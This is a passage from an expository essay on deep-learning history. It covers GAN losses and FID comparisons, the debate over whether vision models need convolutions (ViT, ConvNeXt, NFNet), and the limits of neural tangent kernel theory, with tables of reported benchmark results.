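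FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

Here r stands for real and g for generated. With a single activation, the formula reduces to (μᵣ − μ_g)² + (σᵣ − σ_g)². A generator whose images are right on average but too similar to each other has a small σ_g, so it gets a worse (higher) score. FID therefore penalizes mode collapse as well as poor image quality. But a program that stored and replayed the training images would score almost perfectly.

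Lucic, Kurach and colleagues used FID to compare seven GAN losses in *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017). They tested every loss with essentially the same architecture and 100 random settings of the learning rate and other hyperparameters on each of four datasets, then retrained the best setting 50 times from different random starting weights. Reproducing the study would take almost seven years on a single GPU. The table gives the average FID for four of the losses.

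| Loss | MNIST (digits) | Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | CIFAR-10 (objects) | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original minimax | 9.8 | 29.6 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| Non-saturating | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| Wasserstein, clipping | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| Wasserstein, gradient penalty | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |

Lucic and colleagues concluded that most losses reach similar scores with enough tuning, and that none consistently beats the non-saturating loss. They also found that a nominally worse loss with a large tuning budget could beat a better one with a small budget. The field needed this correction because inventors often reported only their best run. But the average scores differ more than the conclusion suggests. The clipped Wasserstein loss did at least as well as the non-saturating loss on all four datasets, although the difference on digits was negligible. On faces, the gradient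 penalty nearly halved the FID relative to the non-saturating loss.

The study was also consistent with the result of Gulrajani and colleagues. Lucic's team held the architecture fixed, at a design known to work, and asked how good the best result could be. Gulrajani's team varied the architecture with little tuning and asked how often training worked at all. The choice of loss can have little effect on the best result and still greatly affect how often training works. Lucic and colleagues warned that larger networks and more complex images might produce bigger differences.

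### Diffusion models take over

*Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, a 2021 paper by Prafulla Dhariwal and Alexander Nichol of OpenAI, compared diffusion models with GANs. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it over many steps. It is trained by minimizing an ordinary loss, without an opposing network. On 64 × 64 ImageNet images, their model had a better FID than BigGAN-deep, one of the strongest GANs (2.91 against 4.06). Its recall, roughly the share of real images that resemble something the model can generate, was also higher, at about 0.63 compared with 0.48. The diffusion model was slower, since it ran its network 250 times per image and the GAN ran its network once.

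Diffusion models then improved reliably with size and became the basis of many text-to-image and video systems. It is less clear whether the adversarial loss itself was worse, because the models being compared also differed in other ways. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) observe in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* that diffusion researchers had adopted modern network designs, while popular GANs still resembled an architecture from 2015. They suggest that fear of instability discouraged researchers from changing it.

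### A GAN without the tricks

Huang and colleagues set out to build a modern GAN, R3GAN, from a better loss and a better network. The loss combines two ideas from 2018. One is the relativistic pairing that Jolicoeur-Martineau proposed, which scores each generated image against a randomly drawn real one:

L = E[f(D(G(z)) − D(x))]

The generator lowers L and the discriminator raises it. Under the ordinary loss, the generator can succeed by moving all its images just past a single boundary between "fake" and "real", even if they all land in the same place. Pairing in effect puts a boundary near every real image, so ignoring part of the data raises the generator's loss. But Huang and colleagues proved that pairing alone does not ensure convergence, since it fails on examples like the Dirac-GAN. They therefore added two penalties from Mescheder and colleagues, R₁ on real images and R₂ on generated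 ones.

They first tested the loss on StackedMNIST, where each image combines three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 equally common modes. The table shows how many modes a small network covered and the KL divergence between its output and an even spread over them (zero is perfect).

| Loss | Modes covered | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Paired, R₁ and R₂ | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Ordinary, R₁ and R₂ | 693 | 0.927 |
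| Paired, R₁ only | training diverged | – |
| Ordinary, R₁ only | training diverged | – |

The penalties keep training stable, and the pairing restores the missing modes. By comparison, StyleGAN's batch-statistics trick raised coverage on this dataset only from 857 modes to 881, though in a different network.

The failure with R₁ alone is more surprising, since Mescheder and colleagues had proved that R₁ is enough near the equilibrium. But training starts far from the equilibrium, where a penalty on real images does little to control the discriminator's slope around generated ones. In these runs, that slope exploded, and varying the penalty's strength between 0.1 and 100 did not help. R₁ alone had worked in Mescheder's experiments and in StyleGAN, so whether it is enough seems to depend on the network.

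Huang and colleagues then took StyleGAN2 apart and rebuilt it in stages, using FFHQ, a dataset of face photographs, at 256 × 256 pixels. They trained each version on 5 million images.

| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| Stripped of ten special features | 12.46 |
| + new loss | 11.65 |
| + modern residual blocks | 9.95 |
| + wider blocks with grouped convolutions | 7.51 |
| + inverted bottleneck (wider in the middle) | 7.05 |

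With longer training and tuned settings, the final version scored 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. On 64-pixel ImageNet it scored 2.09, better than the 2021 diffusion model's 2.91, but its recall of 0.59 was slightly lower than that of many diffusion models.

These numbers only partly support the idea that a good loss makes the tricks unnecessary. The new loss accounts for 0.81 of the 5.41 points gained after the stripping, and the network design, which borrowed from a 2022 architecture called ConvNeXt, accounts for the rest. Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss allowed them to change the network, which is plausible given the StackedMNIST failures, but the sequence has no run of the rebuilt network with the old loss. The rise to 12.46 also doesn't measure the value of the tricks alone, because stripping made the generator about a quarter smaller and removed features for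 controlling an image's style. R3GAN has delicate design choices too. It uses no momentum (a way of averaging successive updates), no normalization layers and a special initialization. Huang's team found that early in the work, training often failed if they used momentum or normalization.

The rebuilding also overturned some conclusions about architecture. StyleGAN2's generator produces a partial image at every resolution and adds these together, which had helped the original network. In the rebuilt one, removing this feature improved FID from 10.17 to 9.95. StyleGAN2's developers had concluded that residual blocks harm a generator. Huang and colleagues found the opposite and attribute the earlier result to how the blocks were built, including a rescaling of their output that broke the shortcut connections.

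### GANs at larger scale

R3GAN was tested on ImageNet only up to 64 pixels, but later work has used higher resolutions. Hyun, Lee and Heo (2026), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, built both networks from transformer blocks and trained them on compressed images with an approximate version of the R3GAN loss. Their largest model, GAT-XL, reached an FID of 2.18 on 256-pixel ImageNet after 60 passes through the data. MeanFlow, a diffusion-style model that also generates in one step, had scored 3.43 after 240 passes. FID improved steadily with compute, although GANs had a reputation for scaling poorly. The loss alone does not explain these results, because the discriminator also learned to match features from a large pretrained vision model, which helped substantially.

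Scaling up brought new tricks, since larger versions of GAT diverged unless their learning rate was lowered in proportion to their width. Within months the same team trained a successor, CAT, without lowering the generator's learning rate. *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (2026) reports that they kept the discriminator small at every generator size and added a term that keeps the generator's intermediate images consistent with its final one. CAT scored 1.56 in a single step, compared with 1.13 for the best multi-step diffusion model in the paper's comparison.

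Some diffusion systems also use adversarial losses. In distillation, a student network learns to produce in one or a few steps what a diffusion model produces in dozens. If the student learns only to match the diffusion model's average output, its images tend to be blurry, so developers add a discriminator that penalizes unrealistic results. Stability AI used such a loss to train SDXL Turbo, an image generator it released in 2023.

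### Which tricks were real?

The most durable trick is the penalty on the discriminator's slope, which has passed from Mescheder's toy example into StyleGAN, R3GAN and GAT, so it counts as absorbed. Pulling the slope toward 0 has lasted better than pulling it toward 1, as the Dirac-GAN analysis would suggest. Minibatch discrimination looks like a patch for a loss that tolerated missing modes, a problem that pairing addresses more directly. Label smoothing was a patch for overconfident discriminators and weight clipping for overly steep ones, and R3GAN uses neither. Spectral normalization served the same purpose as the slope penalties and is now optional. Separate learning rates are not a general requirement, since CAT trains both networks at the same rate.

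Researchers in 2018 had both parts of R3GAN's loss, but they could not have known how few of the old tricks a better network would need. If they had removed the tricks from the networks of the time, image quality would probably have dropped, as it did when Huang and colleagues removed them from StyleGAN2, and they would reasonably have concluded that the tricks were necessary. Even a carefully matched comparison like Lucic's could rank the losses only for the architecture it used.

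## Did image recognition need convolutions?

Most GANs were built out of convolutional networks, and so were nearly all the leading image classifiers between 2012 and 2020. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across an image and computes a weighted sum at every position:

y(i, j, k) = Σ w(a, b, c, k) x(i + a, j + b, c)

Here x(i, j, c) is the input at row i and column j in channel c. A color image has three channels, for red, green and blue. Each output channel k shows where one pattern occurs. The sum runs over all input channels and a small neighborhood, often 3 by 3 pixels.

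Two assumptions about images keep a convolutional layer small. For a 32 by 32 color image and 64 output channels, a dense layer, which connects every input to every output, would have 3,072 inputs, 65,536 outputs and about 201 million weights. Locality is the assumption that a pattern can be detected from nearby pixels alone. Connecting each output to only a 3 by 3 patch in three colors leaves it 27 inputs and cuts the total to about 1.8 million weights. Weight sharing is the assumption that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting everywhere. It lets all 1,024 positions use the same weights, which leaves 27 for each of the 64 channels, or 1,728 in total.

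Together these assumptions form an inductive bias, which is something a learning system favors before it has seen any data. Many researchers thought that good computer vision depended on this bias. They also believed that it made a network's answer independent of where an object appeared, and that it explained what networks learned: early layers found edges, later ones combined the edges into shapes such as wheels, and the last ones recognized the car. In 2018, before anyone had built a competitive image network without convolutions, new results cast doubt on the beliefs about position and shape.

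### Moving an image by one pixel

In the 1980s Kunihiko Fukushima, whose "neocognitron" inspired modern convolutional networks, argued that shifting a pattern would not change the network's final response at all. This can be proved for an idealized network in which every layer computes an output at every position. Moving the image moves each layer's output by the same amount, so adding up the last layer over all positions gives the same total wherever the object is.

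In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) showed trained networks 1,000 ImageNet photographs twice, with a one-pixel shift that people cannot see. When the photographs were shrunk and placed in a black frame, two trained versions of ResNet-50 (a 50-layer residual network) changed their top answer 20% and 29% of the time. With ordinary crops the figures were 6% and 14%, so the often-quoted 30% is close to the worst case.

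The theorem does not hold for practical networks because they skip positions to save computation. If a detector responds only when a pattern sits exactly at the center of its window, and the network keeps every second output, the network detects the pattern at even positions and misses it at odd ones. In one of the networks that Azulay and Weiss tested, the skipping compounds over the layers to a factor of 60 in each direction, so they expected exact invariance for only one shift in 3,600. Skipping does no harm if the detector's response varies smoothly enough that the kept values determine the skipped ones, but the responses in the deep layers of modern networks varied too sharply.

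Training on randomly shifted crops did not solve the problem either, because it taught networks to ignore shifts only in images that resembled the training photographs. Blurring the internal signals before skipping positions and using more varied crops both helped, but neither fully solved the problem. Fukushima's argument was correct for networks that don't skip positions, but almost nobody used them.

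### Texture or shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested the belief that convolutional neural networks (CNNs) recognize objects by shape. They made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and asked people and networks to name the object. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, AlexNet 42.9%, and ResNet-50 22.1%.

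People soon took this result to mean that convolutional networks are inherently biased toward texture, although the same experiments suggested that the training data was responsible. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer helped identify the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time, with no change to its architecture. They also showed why ordinary ImageNet training favors local detail. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right answer among its top five predictions for 70% of ordinary ImageNet images, but for only 10% of the repainted ones. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) traced the bias mainly to training objectives and data augmentation (random changes to the training images), according to a later summary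 in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025).

Burgert and colleagues also object to the test itself. The artificial images had texture across the background as well as on the object, which gave texture an advantage with networks that add up evidence across the picture. The "texture" often included recognizable pieces of shape. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them toward shape.

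The researchers instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall shape, but only 28% with a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up the parts. People kept 76% with the 6 by 6 grid. The researchers conclude that these networks rely on local shape, not texture. This goes a little further than the data, because by their own measures the filter left about half of the texture signal, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape signal.

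The comparison between training methods is more reliable because it uses the same images and shuffling. A ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62% of its accuracy on the finely shuffled images, more than double the share kept with basic training. Some other convolutional designs remained fragile despite modern training, so architecture has some influence. But *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), which tested recognition from fragments of an object's outline, found no significant difference in accuracy between convolutional networks and transformers trained only on ImageNet (32.5% and 31.2%). The original measurements are still valid, but these results refute the explanation that convolution caused them.

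### Transformers for images

The belief that good vision required convolutions lasted until 2020, when *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al.) introduced the vision transformer, or ViT. It cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a vector. It adds a trained vector that marks the patch's position, then processes the patches as a language model processes words. From the first layer on, each patch can use information from any other, and the design doesn't specify which patches are neighbors.

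A Vision Transformer has to learn the spatial layout of image patches from data, and to some extent it does. After training, nearby patches had similar position vectors, as did patches in the same row or column. In the early layers, some attention heads focused on nearby patches, much like a convolution, while others attended across most of the image.

ViTs needed many images to learn these things. When trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, they were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size. Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google then trained both kinds of network on random subsets of JFT-300M, the company's private collection of 303 million labeled images. A small ViT did much worse than a ResNet-50 that needed about the same computation when both were trained on 9 million images, but better when they were trained on 90 million or more.

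They also compared networks trained on the full collection by how much pretraining compute each used. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The hybrids in the table feed the output of a convolutional network into a transformer.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Pretraining compute (exaFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 80.7 | 96 |
| ViT-B/32 | 80.7 | 55 |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.2 | 224 |
| Small hybrid | 84.9 | 106 |
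| ResNet-200, three times as wide | 87.2 | 3,306 |
| ViT-L/16 | 87.1 | 1,567 |
| Large hybrid | 87.1 | 1,668 |

Averaged over five datasets, ViTs needed a quarter to half as much compute as ResNets to reach the same accuracy. On ImageNet alone, they needed about half as much. Convolutions still helped the small hybrid, which beat a ViT that had used twice the compute, but they didn't help the large hybrid.

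In the paper's headline comparison, ViT-L/16 slightly outperformed the best earlier ResNet with about a fifteenth of the computing time. Dosovitskiy and colleagues warned that differences in training schedule and optimizer could account for part of such gaps. Their own controlled study supports this, since the factor there was only between two and four.

### A modern convolutional network

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) asked in *A ConvNet for the 2020s* how much of the transformers' lead came from attention and how much from other changes since the 2015 ResNet. They modified a ResNet-50 step by step toward the design of the Swin transformer, without adding attention, and trained every network on ImageNet alone.

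| Step | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original training | 76.1 |
| Modern training recipe | 78.8 |
| Layers redistributed between stages | 79.4 |
| Input cut into patches | 79.5 |
| Separate kernel for each channel, wider layers | 80.5 |
| Inverted bottleneck | 80.6 |
| Layers reordered, 7 by 7 kernels | 80.6 |
| Fewer activation functions | 81.3 |
| Fewer and simpler normalization layers | 81.5 |
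| Separate layers for reducing resolution | 82.0 |
| *Swin transformer of similar size* | *81.3* |

The training recipe alone closed 2.7 points of the original 5.2-point gap. It consisted of longer training, a newer optimizer, and heavier augmentation and regularization, all of which vision transformers already used and the standard ResNet did not. Other researchers had already tried each of the remaining steps in convolutional networks, but not all together. Liu and colleagues called the result ConvNeXt, and R3GAN later borrowed from its design.

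Swin is a slightly imperfect comparison for this argument because it restricts attention to small windows, which gives it a locality bias of its own. Liu and colleagues therefore also built a version of ConvNeXt with the uniform layout of a plain ViT. At three sizes, its accuracy was within 0.2 points of the ViT's. With pretraining on 14 million images, the standard ConvNeXt kept a small lead over Swin, 87.5% to 87.3% for the large versions. But the ViT had overtaken the ResNet only somewhere above 9 million images, and its advantage was clearest at 90 million and beyond, so results at 14 million could not settle what happens at larger scales.

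### Four billion images

Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) ran the larger test at Google DeepMind, in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*. They used NFNet, a purely convolutional network released around the same time as the first ViT papers, without changing its architecture. They pretrained it on JFT-4B, a collection of about 4 billion labeled images, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet. The table compares their best model with published ViTs. Smith and colleagues estimated the compute figures for the ViTs.

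| Network | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Pretraining (thousand TPU-v4 core hours) |
|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | 90.3 | 110 |
| ViT-g/14 | 90.2 | 120 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | 90.3 | 130 |
| ViT-G/14 | 90.45 | 280 |

A change to the fine-tuning raised the NFNet's accuracy to 90.4%. Its loss fell as a power law in compute, and the best way to use more compute was to increase model size and training length at the same rate, as Hoffmann's team had found for transformers trained on text.

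The comparison is imperfect because the ViTs had trained on an earlier, 3-billion-image version of the dataset, and NFNets run less efficiently on hardware other than the chips Smith's team used. It also relies on a single measure, ImageNet accuracy, on which all four networks score within a quarter of a point of each other. But the result is enough to reject the common view that convolutional networks fall behind on web-scale data.

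That view had rested on unequal comparisons. Many ViT papers used the original ResNet as their baseline. The strongest ViTs had used over 500,000 core hours on an older chip, far more than anyone had used on a convolutional network. Before Liu's work, comparisons also often set models trained with new recipes against models trained with old ones. Dosovitskiy's controlled study avoided most of these problems, and its factor of two to four was probably right for the ResNets it tested, but researchers mistakenly read a result about ResNets as a result about convolution. They could have found this out two years earlier, since NFNet was available by 2021.

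### What is left of the case for convolutions

The claim that image recognition *needs* convolutions is refuted. (A purist could object that cutting an image into patches is itself a convolution, with a 16-pixel kernel that moves 16 pixels at a time, but it is only the first layer.)

Convolutions still help when data is scarce, but better training has removed most of their advantage at about a million images, the size of ImageNet. Dosovitskiy's ViT-B/16 reached 77.9% when trained on ImageNet alone. With a later recipe that relied on heavy augmentation, a ViT of the same size reached 81.8%, compared with 82.0% for the matching ConvNeXt. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) describes how some researchers denied that transformers need huge datasets, while others found that ResNets with modern training could match the early ViTs.

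Labeled images remain scarce in medicine. Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026), in *nnFoundation*, pretrained a convolutional network and a transformer on 2.1 million three-dimensional scans. The convolutional network was the best at outlining organs and tumors across 34 datasets, and it beat earlier pretrained models when trained on as few as 10 labeled scans. The transformer was better at classifying whole scans. But in *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025), a ConvNeXt beat a ViT at classifying chest X-rays on three datasets, by 0.2 to 1.0 points when fine-tuning updated all the weights and by 1.6 to 3.2 points when it trained only a small set of added weights.

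Researchers disagree about whether transformers inherently scale better than convolutional networks. Smith and colleagues saw no strong evidence that they do, and took their result as support for the "bitter lesson" that compute and data matter more than clever design. Harsy and colleagues provide some evidence that they do. Their transformer improved substantially when they enlarged it from 205 to 674 million parameters, while a convolutional network enlarged from 102 to 696 million showed no consistent benefit. They therefore kept the small convolutional model, which still outperformed the transformer at outlining and used about 500 GPU-hours of pretraining, compared with 12,500 for the transformer.

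But they scaled both networks with only one pretraining task, reconstructing hidden parts of a scan. That task suited the transformer better, and on classification the convolutional network performed worse with it than with no pretraining. A different task might have changed how well each network scaled, and nobody has run a matched comparison that varies architecture, training task and size together.

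Even the pattern in the radiology results, with each architecture better at a different task, may not be general. *DINOv3* (2025) used a ViT with 6.7 billion parameters as a teacher for smaller ViTs and convolutional networks. Among students using about 80 billion operations per image, the convolutional network, a ConvNeXt, was better at classification (89.2% against 88.0% on ImageNet with corrected labels), and the ViT was better at labeling every pixel of a scene (48.8 against 46.3 on a standard overlap score). This is the reverse of what Harsy and colleagues found, though the transformer teacher may have favored the ViT student.

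### What current systems use

Most of the largest general-purpose image models are now transformers. Convolutional networks reach nearly the same accuracy with equal compute, so convenience probably explains much of this preference. A company that already trains transformers on text can use similar components for images, an advantage that Smith and colleagues acknowledge.

Convolutional networks remain common on small devices and in medical imaging. The DINOv3 team produced its ConvNeXt versions for hardware with limited resources, partly because convolutional networks are easier to compress into low-precision numbers. *Slimmable ConvNeXt* (2026) reports 81.6% accuracy on ImageNet with 13% fewer operations than a comparable adjustable transformer, which reached 80.2%. But fewer operations do not always mean more speed. In *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family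 for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026), a small ViT processed more images per second on a server GPU than any other network tested. The most accurate cell classifier in that study was a convolutional network with 4 million parameters that had learned from a group of other models.

The ViT may now be in the position that convolutions held in 2020. Most language models that accept images first pass them through a separate pretrained visual encoder. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) compared such models with ones that receive raw patches directly. In their experiments the encoder, a ViT, always helped, but by less as compute grew. Extrapolating beyond the range they measured, they predict that models without an encoder will catch up at about 6 × 10²¹ operations, well below the roughly 10²⁵ that recent flagship models use. They expect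 parity first on science problems with simple diagrams, and much later on describing photographs or reading text in images.

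## Why did neural tangent kernel theory fail to describe practical networks?

The main results of neural tangent kernel (NTK) theory are theorems about infinitely wide networks, whereas the advice about recurrent networks, GANs and convolutions came mostly from experiments. For a few years after 2018, many theorists hoped that these theorems would explain deep learning in general.

The theory addressed two puzzles. A network's loss, as a function of its weights, has a complicated shape with many places where gradient descent could stall, yet training usually succeeds. A large network can also memorize randomly assigned labels, but when the labels are real it usually does well on new examples. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proposed following the network's outputs during training instead of its weights. The usual losses are bowl-shaped functions of the outputs,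 and for an infinitely wide network the equation for how the outputs change is simple enough to solve.

### From a network to a kernel

Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network with weights θ on an input x, and θ₀ for the weights at the start of training. As long as the weights stay close to θ₀, a straight-line approximation describes the network well:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

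Here ∇f is the gradient of the output, not of the loss. It has one entry per weight, which shows how a small increase in that weight changes the output. The approximate network is linear in its weights, but its output can still depend on x in a complicated way.

Suppose the loss is half the sum of the squared errors eᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ over the training examples. With very small steps, gradient descent changes the weights at the rate

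dθ/dt = −Σ eᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. The output on any input x then changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −Σ K(x, xᵢ) eᵢ, where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The function K, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a training step on x′ changes the network's output on x. If two photographs have similar gradients, correcting the network's answer on one also shifts its answer on the other. If their gradients are perpendicular, training on one has no immediate effect on the network's answer for the other.

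So far this holds for any network at any moment of training. In the linearized network, however, the gradients never change, so K stays the same throughout. With all the errors in one list e and the values of K for every pair of training examples in a matrix, the equation becomes de/dt = −Ke. Its solution is

e(t) = exp(−Kt) e(0)

Two similar training examples might have K equal to 5.05 between each example and itself and 4.95 between the two. The matrix of these values has eigenvalues 10 and 0.1. The large one belongs to the part of the error that the examples share, and the small one to the part on which they differ. Each part shrinks exponentially at a rate equal to its eigenvalue, so the shared error falls to 1% of its starting value by t = 0.46, and the difference by t = 46. The network therefore learns what the examples have in common a hundred times faster than what distinguishes them.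 Jacot and colleagues saw this as a reason to stop training early, since stopping limits how closely the network fits the parts of the error that shrink slowly, where noise can do the most harm.

If training continues to the end and the output starts at zero, the prediction for a new input is

f(x) = K(x, X) K⁻¹ y

where X stands for all the training inputs and y for their labels. This is kernel regression, a method much older than deep learning. It predicts by comparing the new input with every training example, using a measure of similarity that is fixed in advance.

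### Why the weights barely move

Real networks are not linear in their weights, so the theory also has to show that the approximation stays accurate. Consider a network with one hidden layer of n neurons:

f(x) = (1/√n) Σ aⱼ φ(wⱼ x)

The sum of n random terms grows like √n, so dividing by √n keeps the starting output about the same size as n grows. Each weight's effect on the output is then proportional to 1/√n. To change the output by 1, training can move each of the n neurons' weights by about 1/√n in the helpful direction, since n × 1/√n × 1/√n = 1. A weight that starts at about 1 therefore moves by roughly 0.1 in a network with 100 neurons, and by 0.001 in one with a million.

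When the weights barely change during training, the gradients that depend on them barely change either, and neither does the kernel. Jacot and colleagues proved that in the limit of infinite width, the kernel is the same for every random draw of the starting weights and stays constant during training. It depends only on the network's depth, its nonlinear function and the variance of its starting weights, and not on the data.

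In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) measured how much the weights of networks with three hidden layers changed during training. As they increased the width n, the relative change fell as 1/√n in the first and last layers and as 1/n in the middle layers.

### What the theory promised

If every eigenvalue of the kernel is positive, every part of the training error decays to zero, so gradient descent fits the training data perfectly, however complicated the loss surface looks. In 2018 and 2019, Simon Du, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and others proved this for networks of finite but very large width.

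The kernel also gave bounds on the error on new examples. One of these, which *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) credits to Cao and Gu, is proportional to

L √(yᵀK⁻¹y / N)

for a network of L layers and N training examples. In the example with two training points, labels that lie along the direction with eigenvalue 10 contribute 1/10 to yᵀK⁻¹y, while labels of the same size along the other direction contribute 10. The bound is then ten times worse. So the theory could say which tasks suit a given network, namely those whose labels follow the kernel's large eigenvalues.

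Early experiments seemed to support the theory. Lee and colleagues trained a residual network with 1,024 channels per layer on the full CIFAR-10 dataset of small photographs, and its outputs closely followed those of its linearized version. They concluded that "a surprising number of realistic neural networks" might behave this way. But they used small learning rates and unusually wide networks, and they noted that the gap between a network and its linearization grows with the size of the dataset.

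### Lazy training

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) argued in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that this behavior comes from the scale of a model's output rather than from width itself. If a model's output starts at zero, multiplying it by a large number α means the weights need to move only about 1/α as far to produce the same change. Almost any such model then stays close to its linearization, even if it is small. They called this lazy training. Very wide networks are lazy because the usual way of scaling them has the same effect as a large α.

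They then tested whether lazy networks perform well. The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy of two convolutional networks, each in an ordinary version and a lazy version with α set to ten million.

| Network | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, ordinary | 99.9 | 89.7 |
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0 | 61.7 |
| ResNet, ordinary | 99.4 | 91.0 |
| ResNet, lazy | 55.0 | 56.7 |

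Older methods with fixed features, which also don't learn how to represent an image, had reached 82% to 84%. The lazy networks did not fit even their training data, because many of the kernel's eigenvalues were so small that training hardly progressed in the corresponding directions. Poor optimization therefore explains part of the gap of about 30 points. Another team had reached 77.4% with a linearized convolutional network designed to avoid this problem. Results like these left open the possibility that a good enough kernel would capture most of what a network does.

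### The Vyas study

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, objected to comparing methods at a single dataset size, since the amount of data can change which one performs better. They instead compared scaling exponents, which measure how fast each method's error falls as the number of training examples grows.

Their main task was to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, a dataset of images that a generative model produced to resemble CIFAR-10. The other was to tell whether a digit in a photograph of a house number was odd or even. Both datasets have over 600,000 images, enough to measure a trend, and using only two classes kept the kernel calculations manageable. They used the Myrtle CNN, a convolutional network with 64 channels in its first layer, for the animals and a five-layer convolutional network for the digits.

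On each task they compared three models: the network itself; its empirical kernel, computed from the network's gradients before training; and the infinite kernel, which the empirical kernel approaches as width grows. All three used the same version of gradient descent, with the same learning rate, batch size and momentum. The network also used the scaling from the theorems, so at infinite width all three models would have behaved identically. Any difference between them had to come from the network's finite width.

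| Model | Exponent, animals | Error left after ten times the data, animals | Exponent, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical kernel | 0.185 | 65% | 0.19 |
| Infinite kernel | 0.213 | 61% | 0.22 |
| Network | 0.307 | 49% | 0.28 |

An exponent of 0.307 means that ten times the data multiplies the error by 10⁻⁰·³⁰⁷, or 0.49. The differences compound. With a thousand times the data, the network would keep about 12% of its error, the infinite kernel 23% and the empirical kernel 28%. To halve its error, the network needs about 10 times as much data and the infinite kernel about 26 times as much. (These figures ignore a small correction in the fitted formula, which makes the error level off eventually.)

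Vyas and colleagues varied the setup to see whether the gap would close. The network's exponent was 0.276 with 16 channels and 0.279 with 1,024. Tripling the learning rate raised it to 0.333, and dividing the rate by ten lowered it to 0.262. Removing momentum, removing early stopping, or computing each step from the whole dataset left it between 0.29 and 0.31. All of these values are well above the infinite kernel's.

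Dividing the learning rate by 1,000 did eliminate the gap. The network's exponent fell to 0.204, between those of the two kernels. The kernel's derivation assumes very small steps, so much of the network's advantage on this task seems to come from taking large ones. On a simpler artificial task, though, the network still beat both kernels even when reducing the learning rate further made no difference. It remains unclear how much of the gap the step size explains.

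### Too much width

Since the network must match the infinite kernel at infinite width, and that kernel performed worse, the network's error had to rise at some point as width increased. Vyas and colleagues tested this on 4,000 animal images. The network's error fell at first as they widened it, then rose toward the kernel's. The rise was clearer on house numbers, where they used only 1,000 images and could test up to 4,096 channels. The empirical kernel's error kept falling with width toward the same limit.

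This is awkward for a theory that treats practical networks as approximations to an infinitely wide one, since the network in this setup performed well because of the ways it differed from the infinite one.

### A kernel that keeps changing

The equation df(x)/dt = −Σ K(x, xᵢ) eᵢ also holds for real networks if K can change during training. Vyas and colleagues therefore extracted the kernel again after training. When they fitted this learned kernel to the network's training examples, it was about as accurate as the network. So the network's advantage over its starting kernel comes from how training changes the kernel.

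A fixed-kernel theory could describe the rest of training if the kernel settled down early. Earlier studies suggested that it did, reporting that the kernel changed rapidly in the first few passes through the data and slowly afterwards. Vyas and colleagues found that the kernel hardly improved during the first 140 steps, about half a pass, when the network behaved like its starting kernel. The kernel then improved steadily until the network had fitted over 95% of its training examples. They plotted error and time on logarithmic scales, where a power law appears as a straight line, and considered the earlier measurements compatible with theirs.

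The learned kernel also kept improving as the network saw more examples, up to about a million. But a kernel taken from a network trained on 16,000 or 64,000 images and then held fixed had an exponent of only about 0.10. A learned kernel summarizes well what the network has learned so far, but it does not predict what the network would learn from more data.

These results refute the claim that the kernel explains how well practical networks generalize, at least for the networks and tasks in the study. Vyas and colleagues did not claim that the same would hold for every dataset and architecture, but there is a theoretical reason to expect the failure to be common. When the right answer depends on only a few of many input features, a network can learn to concentrate on those few, while a fixed kernel still compares examples on all of them. Simon and colleagues cite proofs that networks need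 fewer examples than kernel methods on tasks of this kind.

### Two infinite limits

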